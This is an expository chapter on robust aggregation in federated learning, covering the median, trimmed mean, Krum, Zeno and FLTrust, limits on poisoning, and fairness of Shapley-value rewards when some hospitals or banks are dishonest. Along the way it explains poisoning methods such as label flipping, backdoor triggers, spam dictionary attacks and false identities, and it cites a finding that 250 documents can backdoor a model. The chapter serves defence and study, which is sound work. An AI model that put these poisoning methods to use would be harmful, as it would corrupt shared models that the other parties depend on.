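Suppose five hospitals train a model with a single parameter and send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50. The mean is 10.8, although four of the five hospitals sent about 1. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean, which drops the smallest and largest values and averages the rest, is 1.03.

The fifth hospital could have produced any other mean. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights, such as federated averaging, withstands even one dishonest party. A party that knows the others' updates can always choose its own to give the average any value it likes.

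Updates can do damage without being extreme, so rejecting absurd values such as 50 would not be enough. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and mislabeled the images on two of them, so that every 0 became a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on. Those two machines sent updates of moderate size, but the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8% when the updates were averaged. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

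### The median and the trimmed mean

For a model with many parameters, Yin and colleagues apply both rules to one parameter at a time. For the coordinate-wise median, the mediator sorts the values that the parties propose for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it picks a share $\beta$ below one half, drops that share of the values from each end and averages the rest. With five hospitals and $\beta=0.2$, it drops the lowest and the highest value.

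If fewer than half of the parties are dishonest, the median lies within the range of the honest values. The same is true of every value that the trimmed mean keeps, provided $\beta$ is at least the dishonest share $k/m$. If a dishonest value survives the trimming, the remaining dishonest values are too few to account for all the values cut from either end, so at least one honest value lies above it and another below it. To set $\beta$, the mediator therefore needs an upper limit on the number of dishonest parties, which it doesn't need to compute the median. If it sets $\beta$ too high, it throws away honest information.

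How accurate can a robust method be? Yin and colleagues assume that all honest records come from the same distribution, and prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the error that the dishonest parties add, and the second is the usual error from having only $nm$ records. If one of ten hospitals with 1,000 records each is dishonest, the terms are about 0.003 and 0.01 (leaving out constants), so the dishonest hospital increases the error by about a third. The trimmed mean reaches this limit when the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The median has an extra error of order $1/n$, which matters when the parties have few records, but it tolerates more extreme values among the honest updates.

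These guarantees are of little use for large models. The theorem for the median requires more than four parties for every parameter, which ten hospitals training a neural network could not satisfy. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if the honest updates are known only to have a limited spread in every direction, the error of either rule can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For example, a small error in each of a million parameters adds up to an overall error 1,000 times as large. The paper proposes other estimators that avoid this factor. The case for using the median and the trimmed mean on neural networks rests on experiments.

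### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule that treats each update as a whole. Honest updates should lie close together, so the mediator could pick the update with the smallest total distance to all the others. This simple version tolerates only one dishonest party, because two or more can work together to shift the centre of all the updates. The rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, Krum, therefore ignores distant updates. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.)

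For each update $u_i$, the mediator computes the squared distance to every other update and adds up the $m-k-2$ smallest:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. It keeps the update with the smallest score and discards the rest.

With five hospitals and one dishonest party, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, since one neighbour is identical and the other is 0.1 away. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and 50 scores about 4,792. Krum selects 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

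The guarantee requires $2k+2<m$, so it allows one dishonest party among five, or three among ten. It also requires the honest updates to be independent estimates of the same quantity that vary little compared with its size. This condition is harder to meet towards the end of training, when the ideal update shrinks towards zero but the differences between parties' samples remain. Keeping only one update discards what the other honest parties learned in that round. Blanchard and colleagues describe a variant that repeats the selection to use several updates.

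### Checking updates against trusted data

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need an honest majority. A mediator with some data of its own can do without one. In *Zeno* (2018), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta have the mediator try out each update on a small random sample of trusted records. If $x$ stands for the current parameters and $\gamma$ for the step size, an update $u$ would change the parameters to $x-\gamma u$. Its score is

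$$\text{score}(u)=f_r(x)-f_r(x-\gamma u)-\rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on the sample. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss. The last one, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises large updates. The mediator drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the others.

To apply this to the five hospitals, let the parameter be 1 and the loss $x^2/2$, so that the ideal update is 1. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\rho=0.0005$, the values Xie and colleagues used in their experiments, an update of 1.0 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405 and scores 0.0945. The update of 50 overshoots, raises the loss to 8 and scores $-8.75$. With $b=1$, the mediator drops it and averages the other four, which gives 1.0.

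Zeno needs the number of updates it drops, $b$, to be at least the number of dishonest parties, $k$, but a single honest party is enough. If a dishonest update survives, the mediator must have dropped at least one honest update that scored no better than it, so the surviving update can't be much worse for the model than an honest one. The mediator draws its sample after the updates arrive, so nobody can tailor an update to it. Xie and colleagues tested the rule on small photographs with 20 parties and only four trusted images per round. Zeno trained the model better than averaging, the median or Krum when most parties were faulty.

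FLTrust uses trusted data differently. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, let the mediator train on a small clean dataset in every round, just as a party would, which produces an update $g_0$ of its own. The mediator then compares directions. A party's trust score $t_i$ is the cosine of the angle between its update $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. The mediator rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the average, weighted by trust:

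$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the mediator's own update in the five-hospital example is 1.05. All five hospitals' updates are positive, so each has a trust score of 1 and is rescaled to 1.05, including the fifth hospital's update of 50. If the fifth hospital had sent $-50$, its trust score would be 0. With two parameters and $g_0=(1,0)$, an update of $(1,1)$ has a trust score of 0.71, and an update of $(0,1)$ has a score of 0. The mediator leaves its own update out of the average because its dataset is small and may be unusual.

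Cao and colleagues found that fewer than 100 trusted records were enough for FLTrust in their tests. On handwritten digits, with 60% of the parties jointly running an attack tuned to FLTrust, the model's error rate was 4%, the same as for federated averaging without any attack. They also prove a bound that holds for any number of dishonest parties, but only if the loss is bowl-shaped and every party's data come from the same distribution as the trusted data. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted records, so with 100 records it guarantees very little for a model with a million parameters.

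Cao and colleagues mention that Google produces trusted data by asking employees to type on its phone keyboard. A group of hospitals would need clean patient records that represent all its members. If one hospital supplies them, its patients become the standard for judging the other hospitals' records.

| Rule | What the mediator uses | Dishonest parties it tolerates | What honest parties must have in common |
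|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle value for each parameter | Fewer than half | Data from one distribution |
| Trimmed mean | The average for each parameter without the extremes | At most the share $\beta$ cut from each end | Data from one distribution, with few extreme updates |
| Krum | One party's whole update | $k$, if $2k+2<m$ | Updates close to each other |
| Zeno | The average of the $m-b$ best-scoring updates | Up to $b$, which can be all but one | Data that the trusted sample represents |
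| FLTrust | An average weighted by trust | Any number, in theory | Data like the trusted dataset |

All five rules require the mediator to see each party's update, so none works directly with the secure aggregation that MELLODDY used. Attackers who know which rule the mediator uses have defeated many of them. In tests by Cao and colleagues, one such attack raised Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%.

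### What an attacker can always achieve

Could a better rule stop every attack? Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove that none can. Their attacker controls $k$ of the $m$ parties and alters a share $p$ of the data those parties send. It wants some particular outcome, such as a wrong diagnosis for one patient or a model with a high error rate. Training data are a random sample, so this outcome has some probability $\mu$ even if everyone is honest. Whatever the learning method, there is an attack that raises the probability to

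$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}$$

If $\mu=0.1$ and the attacker fully controls one party in five, the exponent is 0.8 and the probability rises to 0.16. If that party alters only half of its data, the probability rises only to about 0.13.

The attacker can do harm without false labels by sending only records that an honest party might also have sent. These records can pass a safety screen that checks them one by one.

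The proof starts with an attacker who controls every record. Before sending each record, the attacker draws a candidate at random from the honest data and simulates the rest of the training. It sends the candidate if the simulation ends in the bad outcome, and otherwise draws another. The resulting datasets follow the honest distribution conditioned on the bad outcome. If honest training ends in the bad outcome with probability $\mu$, every dataset that leads to it becomes $1/\mu$ times as likely under the attack, and the bad outcome is certain.

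Now suppose that the attacker controls only a share $q=pk/m$ of the records. The increase of $1/\mu$ is a product of factors, one for each record, and the attacker now gets only some of these factors. If one averages over the possible choices of records by multiplying (the geometric mean), the increase is $(1/\mu)^q$. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean. The datasets that lead to the bad outcome had a total probability of $\mu$, so they now have at least

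$$\mu\cdot\left(\frac{1}{\mu}\right)^{q}=\mu^{1-q}$$

In the example, each of these datasets becomes at least $10^{0.2}\approx1.58$ times as likely. This holds on average over the possible sets of $k$ parties, so at least one set does that well.

This attack would take far too much computation to be practical. With 20,000 records and $\mu=0.1$, the proof allows more than 200 million simulated training runs per record to come within 0.01 of the guaranteed probability. The attacker also sees all the records sent so far, which hospitals would not normally show each other. But the theorem gives only a minimum. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments with 5% false records, where $pk/m$ was 0.05, the theorem guarantees a rise from 0.1 to only 0.11, but the attacker achieved much more by using false labels.

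This particular attack achieves little against a method that almost never fails on honest data. If honest training leads to the bad outcome only once in a million times, the formula guarantees an attacker who controls one party in five a probability of about 16 in a million.

### Why it helps to know who sent which record

More data alone do not overcome poisoning. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, cite a 1993 proof about an attacker who can alter each record of a single dataset with probability $\alpha$. In that case, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, however large the dataset. When $\alpha$ is 5%, this limit is about 5.3%.

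Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the situation is better when the records come from several parties and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. If the honest parties' data come from the same distribution, a method exists whose error approaches the best possible as each party supplies more records. The method measures how much two parties' datasets differ by looking for the model $h$ whose error rates on them are furthest apart:

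$$d(S_i,S_j)=\sup_{h}\,\bigl|R_i(h)-R_j(h)\bigr|$$

Here $R_i(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on party $i$'s data $S_i$. The mediator accepts a party if its distance to at least half of the other parties is below a threshold, and then trains as usual on the accepted data. Honest parties pass because, with enough records, any model has about the same average loss on each of their datasets. A dishonest party can pass too, but only if its data are close to those of at least one honest party, in which case the data can't do much harm.

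The resulting error, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(m-k)\,n}}+\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

This closely resembles the limit of Yin and colleagues. For ten hospitals with 1,000 records each, one of them dishonest, the sum is about 0.014. With four dishonest hospitals it is 0.026, still below the error of about 0.032 that a hospital would have if it trained alone. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even if some participants are malicious. However, the constants matter when the gap is as small as it is with four dishonest hospitals.

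The method depends on knowing which party sent each record. If the mediator merges all the data before training, some attacker can keep the error from approaching zero, even when the training procedure is robust and a perfect model exists. With a tenth of the parties dishonest, this attack pushes the error above 1.4% in more than one case in twenty, no matter how many records there are. Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence also uses the source of each record, which its second network learns to predict.

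Adding parties does not remove the attacker's influence if the dishonest share stays the same. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if $k$ of $m$ parties are dishonest and every party holds $n$ records, some attacker can force an error of at least $\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{8n}$ with probability greater than 1/20. Twenty hospitals with two dishonest members therefore face the same lower bound on error as ten with one. Doubling every hospital's records halves that bound.

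A mediator could not simply run this method on a neural network. To find the distance between two datasets, it would have to search through every model that training could produce, and Konstantinov and colleagues do not consider how much computation the method needs. The parties would also have to give the mediator their data.

### When honest parties differ

The results so far mostly assume that honest parties have similar data, which real hospitals and banks often don't. Suppose ten hospitals send updates for one parameter. Nine send 0 and the tenth sends 9. If the tenth is dishonest, the average of the honest updates is 0. But if the tenth is honest and has unusual patients, and one of the nine is dishonest and sent 0 to hide the difference, the honest average is 1. The mediator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its estimate of the honest average will be off by at least 0.5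 in one of them.

The same argument works for any number of dishonest parties up to half. If honest updates can differ by $z$, then no rule that uses only the updates can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{k}{m-k}\cdot\frac{z}{2}$$

More records per party do not reduce this error, because the difference between the hospitals is real, not a result of small samples. The error disappears only if the parties become more alike or the mediator gets other information about which parties are honest.

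Robust rules can fail when parties are dissimilar, even without an attack. If three honest hospitals send the updates $(3,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$, the average is $(1,1,1)$, but the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model learns nothing. Krum keeps one hospital's update and ignores the other two. Ignoring updates in this way also affects what an unusual hospital can earn.

A mediator can use trusted data to decide which parties are right, provided that the data represent all the honest parties. In Xie and colleagues' analysis of Zeno, the error that remains after long training shrinks as more honest parties join, if all parties draw from the same distribution and the mediator drops exactly as many updates as there are dishonest parties. When the parties' data differ, the error bound contains a term of order $b/m$, the share of updates that the mediator drops. This term does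 not shrink as more parties join if the dishonest share stays the same. This is a limit of their proof, and another method might do better. The analysis also assumes that the mediator can sample from the whole training dataset, which it can't do when hospitals keep their records to themselves.

Another option is to learn a separate model for each party instead of one joint model. Konstantinov and colleagues describe a result that Qiao proved in 2018 for parties that agree on the correct labels but see different kinds of cases. Even if some parties are dishonest, a mediator can learn a good separate model for each party, but it can't reliably learn one model that is good for all of them. Separate models may therefore be safer than a shared one for hospitals with very different patients.

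### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Pejo and colleagues write that no robust rule, including Krum and Zeno, is a complete solution, especially when the parties' data differ. For example, the attack that Che and colleagues tested often succeeded against a rule designed to resist outliers.

Sameera and colleagues' defence, GShield, uses the first rounds of training to estimate how similar honest updates normally are, and later rejects updates that fall outside this range. They compared it with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME, a rule that groups similar updates, in tests where the parties' data differed and attackers had relabelled one class as another. The model's accuracy on the attacked class improved by 43% to 65% after GShield removed malicious and low-quality updates. But the method assumes that nobody attacks during the first rounds, so a party that is dishonest from the start could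 distort the range the mediator later uses to judge everyone's updates.

Attackers may also behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnCAgg* that rules with a fixed limit on the number of dishonest parties handle this poorly. A mediator that always drops three updates loses three honest ones in a round without attacks, and drops too few when five parties attack. Rules that sort updates into two groups and trust the larger one also discard honest updates when there is no attack, and they trust the attackers when attackers are in the majority. Zhang and colleagues also report that Zeno and FLTrust perform much worse when the number of attackers varies.

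Zhang and colleagues observed that dishonest updates usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other. Their method, EnCAgg, requires the mediator to know at least two honest parties. It reduces every update to the two dimensions in which the updates differ most, then looks for a dense group of updates around those from the known honest parties. Because honest updates are often scattered, EnCAgg generates artificial ones at the edge of the group, which can connect it to honest updates further out. EnCAgg outperformed the rules it was compared with on digits, photographs and news data, with both few and many attackers.

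Zhang and colleagues criticised FLTrust, for which Cao and colleagues had reported good results six years earlier. In each of these cases, the people who designed a new defence also chose the attacks and the competing rules. Their tests are good evidence that the older rules have weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the newest rule will withstand attacks its designers did not try. The newer defences also replace one assumption with another. GShield needs a safe start instead of trusted data, and EnCAgg works without a limit on the number of attackers if there are parties that the mediator already knows to be honest.

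### How many dishonest parties to expect

Tests with 20%, 40% or 60% dishonest parties may exaggerate the danger of poisoning, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). They argue that an attacker could realistically control only a very small share of the devices in a production system (one in everyday use), and that simple defences are then enough against attacks on overall accuracy. In a network of a million phones, 20% would mean 200,000 compromised phones.

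This argument is convincing for phones, but it does not apply to a small group of organisations. One dishonest company among ten is already 10% of the parties. The members of such a group know each other, sign contracts and can go to court, which makes cheating less likely but does not limit the damage if one of them cheats.

The argument also concerns overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Researchers have disagreed about backdoors as well. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, cites both *Can you really backdoor federated learning?* and *Attack of the tails: Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning*. When data is pooled in one place, even a small share of poisoned data can be harmful, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

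The smallest groups have few rules to choose from. Three hospitals with one dishonest member can't rely on Krum's guarantee, which requires at least five parties. They could use the median if the two honest hospitals have similar patients, or a rule based on trusted data if they can agree on whose data to trust.

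## Why a fair reward rule must withstand dishonest parties

Robust training limits what a dishonest party can do to the model, but it leaves open how much the mediator should pay that party. The fairness conditions behind the Shapley value don't settle this either, because they apply to whatever the parties submit. A rule can meet every one of them and still reward a party for data that harm the others. The argument has six premises:

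1. A party's reward rises with the measured value of its contribution.
2. The mediator measures this value from what the party submits, using a limited test.
3. The party chooses what to submit.
4. Some submissions raise the measured value without being as useful as they look.
5. If the values must add up to a fixed total, any excess that one party receives comes out of the other parties' shares.
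6. Fairness is about what the parties really contribute.

If these claims are true, the conditions guarantee only that rewards are fair given what the parties report, so a rule that ignores misreporting can violate the fairness standard meant to justify it. The argument does not show how often this happens, and the problem does not arise if all parties are honest.

### What the fairness conditions compare

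The monotonicity condition links reward to measured value, and Sim and colleagues define it by comparing two possible collections of submitted datasets. So if a hospital alters its records in a way that raises its measured contributions, strict monotonicity requires the mediator to give it a larger reward than it would get for the real records.

A party's measured value also depends on what the mediator tests. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) simulated 4 or 20 parties that trained models on photographs, film reviews and census data. Each party received separate scores for its contribution to the model's accuracy, equal treatment of two groups, stability under random noise and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. These scores were largely unrelated, so a party that improved accuracy could have no effect on equal treatment or even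 harm it.

The choice of validation records also affects Shapley values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that adding noise to the validation set pushed the Shapley values of unchanged training records towards zero.

Choosing what data to submit is not in itself dishonest. Sim and colleagues define a party's true dataset as the one that captures everything the party knows, so a party may honestly correct outliers or add slightly shifted copies of its images. But a party that knows the validation set can use the same freedom to leave out accurate records that don't suit it, and the mediator receives a prepared dataset in both cases.

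### Who pays for an inflated value

In the example of the three hospitals that share 20 units, A and B each receive 7.67 and C receives 4.67. Suppose C trims its data to suit the validation set, so that a model trained on C's data alone scores 9 instead of 6. No other group's utility changes, so the joint model is no better than before. C comes first in a third of the joining orders and adds 3 more units each time, so its Shapley value rises by 1 to 5.67. A and B fall to 7.17 each because they add less when they join straight after C. A, for example, adds 5 units instead of 8.

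If the hospitals all take the full model and settle in money, C pays 3 units instead of 6, and A and B receive 1.5 each instead of 3. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) impose a similar constraint on a market in which parties both sell data and buy models, in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. The parties' total payments for better models must equal their total earnings from data, so if one party earns too much, another loses.

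Model rewards have no fixed total. If each hospital instead gets a model whose value is proportional to its Shapley value, the value of C's model rises from 12.2 to 15.8, and A and B still get the full model. A and B would lose only if C inflated its Shapley value above theirs, because the scheme sets each reward relative to the highest Shapley value. If an outside sponsor paid each party separately, only the sponsor would lose money. Even then, C would receive more than an honest hospital with the same data, which is unfair to that hospital.

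### Why reports are not enough

The parties' agreement to the rule does not make every reward it gives fair, because the rule was chosen to match rewards to contributions. C's trimming took almost no effort and improved nothing. Sim and colleagues add that misreporting can drive honest parties away, since they may not want to benefit parties that harm them.

A real contribution here means an effect on the model, wherever the data come from. A hospital that supplied artificial records would have made a contribution if those records improved diagnoses for everyone. Ghorbani and Zou defend the Shapley value as an equitable measure of data, but they do not propose paying people exactly that value. They point out that it leaves out matters such as privacy.

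### A party that corrects 19 predictions and spoils 10

The premise most open to doubt is that some submissions look more useful than they are. To test it, suppose a mediator has 1,000 validation records, 30 of which belong to one group of patients. Adding Hospital D's data corrects 19 predictions outside this group, but a false association in the data makes 10 predictions inside it wrong.

| Validation records | Correct without D | Correct with D |
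|---|---|---|
| The group (30) | 27 (90.0%) | 17 (56.7%) |
| Everyone else (970) | 873 (90.0%) | 892 (92.0%) |
| All (1,000) | 900 (90.0%) | 909 (90.9%) |

D has raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. If D raises accuracy by about as much when it joins smaller sets of hospitals, its Shapley value is positive, and the mediator pays D for data that raise the group's error rate from 10% to 43%.

In this example, D would earn a larger reward by being honest. Its data would have added 1.9 points without the false association, so a party that cares only about its reward would remove that association. D has a motive to cheat if it gains in some other way, like the bank in Hayes and Ohrimenko's mortgage example, or if it wants to do harm. The reward then limits what D loses by attacking, because D gives up 1.0 point of measured value but is still rewarded for the other 0.9.

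D loses less when the group makes up a smaller share of the validation set. If the set contained only 3 patients from the group and D's data made the model's prediction wrong for one of them, D would lose 0.1 points.

D's contribution would be −15.7 points if the utility function were instead the equally weighted average of accuracy for the group and accuracy for everyone else. But the mediator would first have to know which group to protect. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 groups defined by one attribute and 760 defined by two, and many of these would have only a handful of validation records.

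A thousand records is also a small sample for measuring such a small difference. D's data changed 29 predictions. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a net gain of nine or more would still happen about 7% of the time.

### Valuation as a filter

Defenders of the reward rule reasonably reply that harmful data should have a low or negative value, so the mediator can identify poisoners from scores it must calculate anyway. Evidence supports this.

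In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a program that learns to recognise spam from the emails that people receive. The attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes learns to associate these words with spam and starts to misclassify legitimate email. In one version of the attack, it misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when the attacker controlled 1% of the training data.

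Their defence, "reject on negative impact", tests each message before training on it. It trains SpamBayes on 20 random messages, once with the new message and once without, and compares the errors on 50 validation messages. It repeats this five times with fresh samples and rejects the message if the average increase in errors is large. This roughly estimates a semivalue that puts all its weight on groups of 20 messages.

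Each attack message added to SpamBayes's training data reduced the number of legitimate emails it recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, whereas none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary one. The attack's effect was easy to measure, though, because one message containing a whole dictionary outweighs 20 normal messages.

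Ghorbani and Zou used low Shapley values to find mislabelled records in three datasets: 3,000 emails with 600 false labels, 1,000 flower photographs with 100, and 1,000 pictures of clothes with 100. In all three, they needed fewer checks with Shapley values than with leave-one-out values. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for the flowers, but for the emails and clothes they did about as well as checking in random order.

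Removing low-valued data can also improve a model. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a web search, dropped those with negative values and weighted the rest by value. The model's accuracy on 400 images that experts had taken and labelled rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

Later tests found the filter useful but far from exact. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven valuation methods on samples of 1,000 records, with between 5% and 20% of the labels flipped. The Shapley value detected false labels better than random guessing, but leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value did not.

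The F1 score combines the share of flagged records that are false with the share of false records that the method flags. On one dataset with 20% false labels, the best method had an F1 score of 0.65. The runner-up, a version of the Shapley value for a simple model that compares each case with its nearest neighbours, scored 0.53, and random guessing scored 0.29. If the runner-up flagged 200 records, the same as the number of false labels, 94 of them would have had correct labels.

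The best method was also not the best for every task. According to *LossVal* (2024), it did well on false labels in classification but struggled with noisy measurements and with regression, so a mediator would need some idea of what kind of bad data to expect. But these tests concern single records. A careless party should be easier to find because the mediator can average over all its records.

The best recent detection results are for whole parties that attack on purpose. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) tests a method based on the Shapley value in federated learning. It reports a 0.99 probability that a random attacker looks more suspicious than a random honest party when attackers flip diagnoses on chest X-rays, and 0.97 when they plant a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten characters.

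On the X-rays, the joint model scored 0.84 at telling sick patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Krum or the trimmed mean, it scored 0.71 to 0.78, because these rules treated the flipped diagnoses as ordinary differences between parties.

Attackers who knew exactly how the method worked lowered detection to 0.94 in one attack and 0.92 in another. With one attacker and nine honest parties, 0.92 means that on average 0.7 honest parties look more suspicious than the attacker. So a mediator that expelled the most suspicious party could easily expel an honest one.

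### Why random errors are easier to find than chosen ones

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the filter works perfectly. If replacing a bad record with a good one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the training set, then no bad record has a higher Shapley value than a good one. The mediator can then get the best training set of its size by keeping as many of the highest-valued records as there are good ones.

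Random label errors usually meet this condition, which helps explain the success with mislabelled data. But an attacker can choose data that violate it. If the mediator replaced hospital D's data with an honest hospital's data, which correct only five predictions, accuracy would fall from 90.9% to 90.5%. Any filter based on accuracy that admits the honest hospital would therefore also admit D.

### Harm that a valuation misses

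A party can plant a backdoor without losing any of its reward, as the example of hospital C showed. Sim and colleagues note that a party can add triggers to its data without lowering validation accuracy, as long as the model's most likely answer for each validation record stays the same. *Rewarding the Heroes* shows that some valuation methods can still detect a backdoor. The trigger in its test was a fixed pattern of pixels, and other kinds of trigger may be harder to detect.

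Nelson and colleagues found a similar problem with targeted attacks. They describe a contractor who wants to stop a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam full of words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. The attack changed SpamBayes's classification of 60% of the targeted messages even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each message. The "Reject on negative impact" defense could not distinguish this spam from ordinary spam. The attack affects how the filter classifies a future email, and the validation messages may include nothing like that email.

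Small groups cause mistakes in both directions. D gets a reward although it harms the group, while an honest hospital with unusual patients can appear harmful. A mediator that rejected every party with a negative value would have excluded the Nottingham centre from the colon cancer model, although nothing suggests that its data were false.

A better validation set can help. In another test, Ghorbani and Zou trained a model to recognise gender from photographs of faces. Only 21% of the photographs showed women, and only 5% showed Black people. They calculated the value of each photograph using a test collection balanced by sex and skin colour. All the photographs with negative values showed men, and the most valuable fifth showed women. When they used these values to select and weight the photographs, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. However, they knew from earlier research which groups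 such models served badly, whereas a mediator facing an attacker may not know which group is the target.

A mediator that values each party's data on its own would also miss harm that appears only when datasets are combined, as in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. The Shapley value can attribute part of this harm to honest parties.

### Contracts, audits and secure hardware

Hospitals and banks that know each other may still need a reward rule that withstands cheating, because each of their other safeguards leaves gaps. They can sign contracts, audit each other's data and train the model on secure hardware, and a well-known hospital also has a reputation to lose. These safeguards make cheating less attractive, especially to a strategic party that weighs a possible fine against a higher reward.

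Secure hardware does not stop an attack like that of Hayes and Ohrimenko, which requires only false records. Ohrimenko and colleagues also use secure hardware in their data market, so that the market cannot copy or resell the data. They still had to design a special payment rule, because the ordinary Shapley value can reward a party for entering the same data several times.

An auditor could compare a random sample of the submitted records with the originals. If a party has altered half of its records, a sample of ten would miss all the altered ones only about once in a thousand audits. Sampling works much less well against small attacks. If 250 of a party's 100,000 documents carry a backdoor, a sample of 100 misses them all 78% of the time. The auditor would need to read about 1,200 documents for a 95% chance of including one with a backdoor, and would also have to recognise it.

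If a hospital submits only real records but leaves out the inconvenient ones, every record an auditor samples will match its original. The auditor would also have to look for missing records. Parties that chose federated learning to keep their records private may also find outside inspection unacceptable.

A contract is useful only if the other parties can prove a breach. If they took D to court, D could reply that the agreed measurement showed an improvement of 0.9 points, and that the false association was an honest mistake or a peculiarity of its patients. Contracts are easier to enforce if they refer to a measurement that is hard to manipulate, so they do not replace a better reward rule.

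### Filtering and paying

A mediator can use one method to keep bad data out of the model and another to divide the rewards, but the reward rule must still withstand dishonesty because a party can inflate its reward without damaging the model. For example, it can submit copies of real records, in which case robust training may have nothing to remove. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a party that misreports its data to change the measured utility of particular groups. It leaves open what to do if the party also attacks the joint model at the same time.

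A mediator also cannot reliably use the payment scores to decide whom to exclude. Wang and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the utility function, no test based only on Shapley values is guaranteed to do better than guessing when comparing the usefulness of two datasets.

They illustrate this with three parties and a validation set that contains three kinds of case in equal numbers. If each party's data cover a different kind, each party has a Shapley value of 1/3. If instead parties 1 and 2 both cover the same two kinds and party 3 covers the remaining one, each Shapley value is still 1/3, because parties 1 and 2 share the credit for what they both cover. But removing party 1 would not reduce the utility in the second case, whereas it would reduce it by a third in the first. Equal payments may be reasonable in both cases, but nobody can tell from them which party the others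 could do without.

Lin and colleagues measured how much a model's performance changed when they added or removed a party or a record, and found no strong correlation with the Shapley value. They suggest that this is because the Shapley value averages a party's marginal contributions, which hides how much they can vary from group to group.

If the mediator pays only for data that passes its filter, a hospital that it wrongly rejects receives nothing for real data. When the group shares a fixed sum, that hospital's share goes to the others, which gives them a financial interest in a filter that rejects too much.

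## Copied data and false identities

A party can also raise its reward without altering any records, by entering the same data under several identities. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) call this replication in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. The party gives each identity a copy of its data and collects all their rewards. They assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the data, so duplicating records within a single dataset leaves the utility unchanged and gains the party nothing. Extra identities can still increase its total reward, because the mediator calculates a reward for each of them. A reward rule is replication-robust if a party's identities together never earn more than the party would have earned under one.

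### Why the Shapley value rewards copies

Suppose A and B hold equivalent data, and either dataset alone gives a utility of 1. Whoever joins first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Now A enters under $k$ identities. With B, that makes $k+1$ identities, each equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/(k+1)$. A collects

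$$k\cdot\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If A takes part under several identities, its combined share of the reward is 2/3 with two identities, 3/4 with three and 10/11 with ten. The joint model is no better than before, but B's reward falls towards zero as A adds identities.

Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency gives A $k/(k+1)$. Symmetry requires equal rewards for all the identities because each adds the same to every group, and efficiency requires the rewards to add up to 1. A and B would get 1/2 each if the mediator applied these conditions to owners, but it sees only identities. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) proves that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full amount and be replication-robust.

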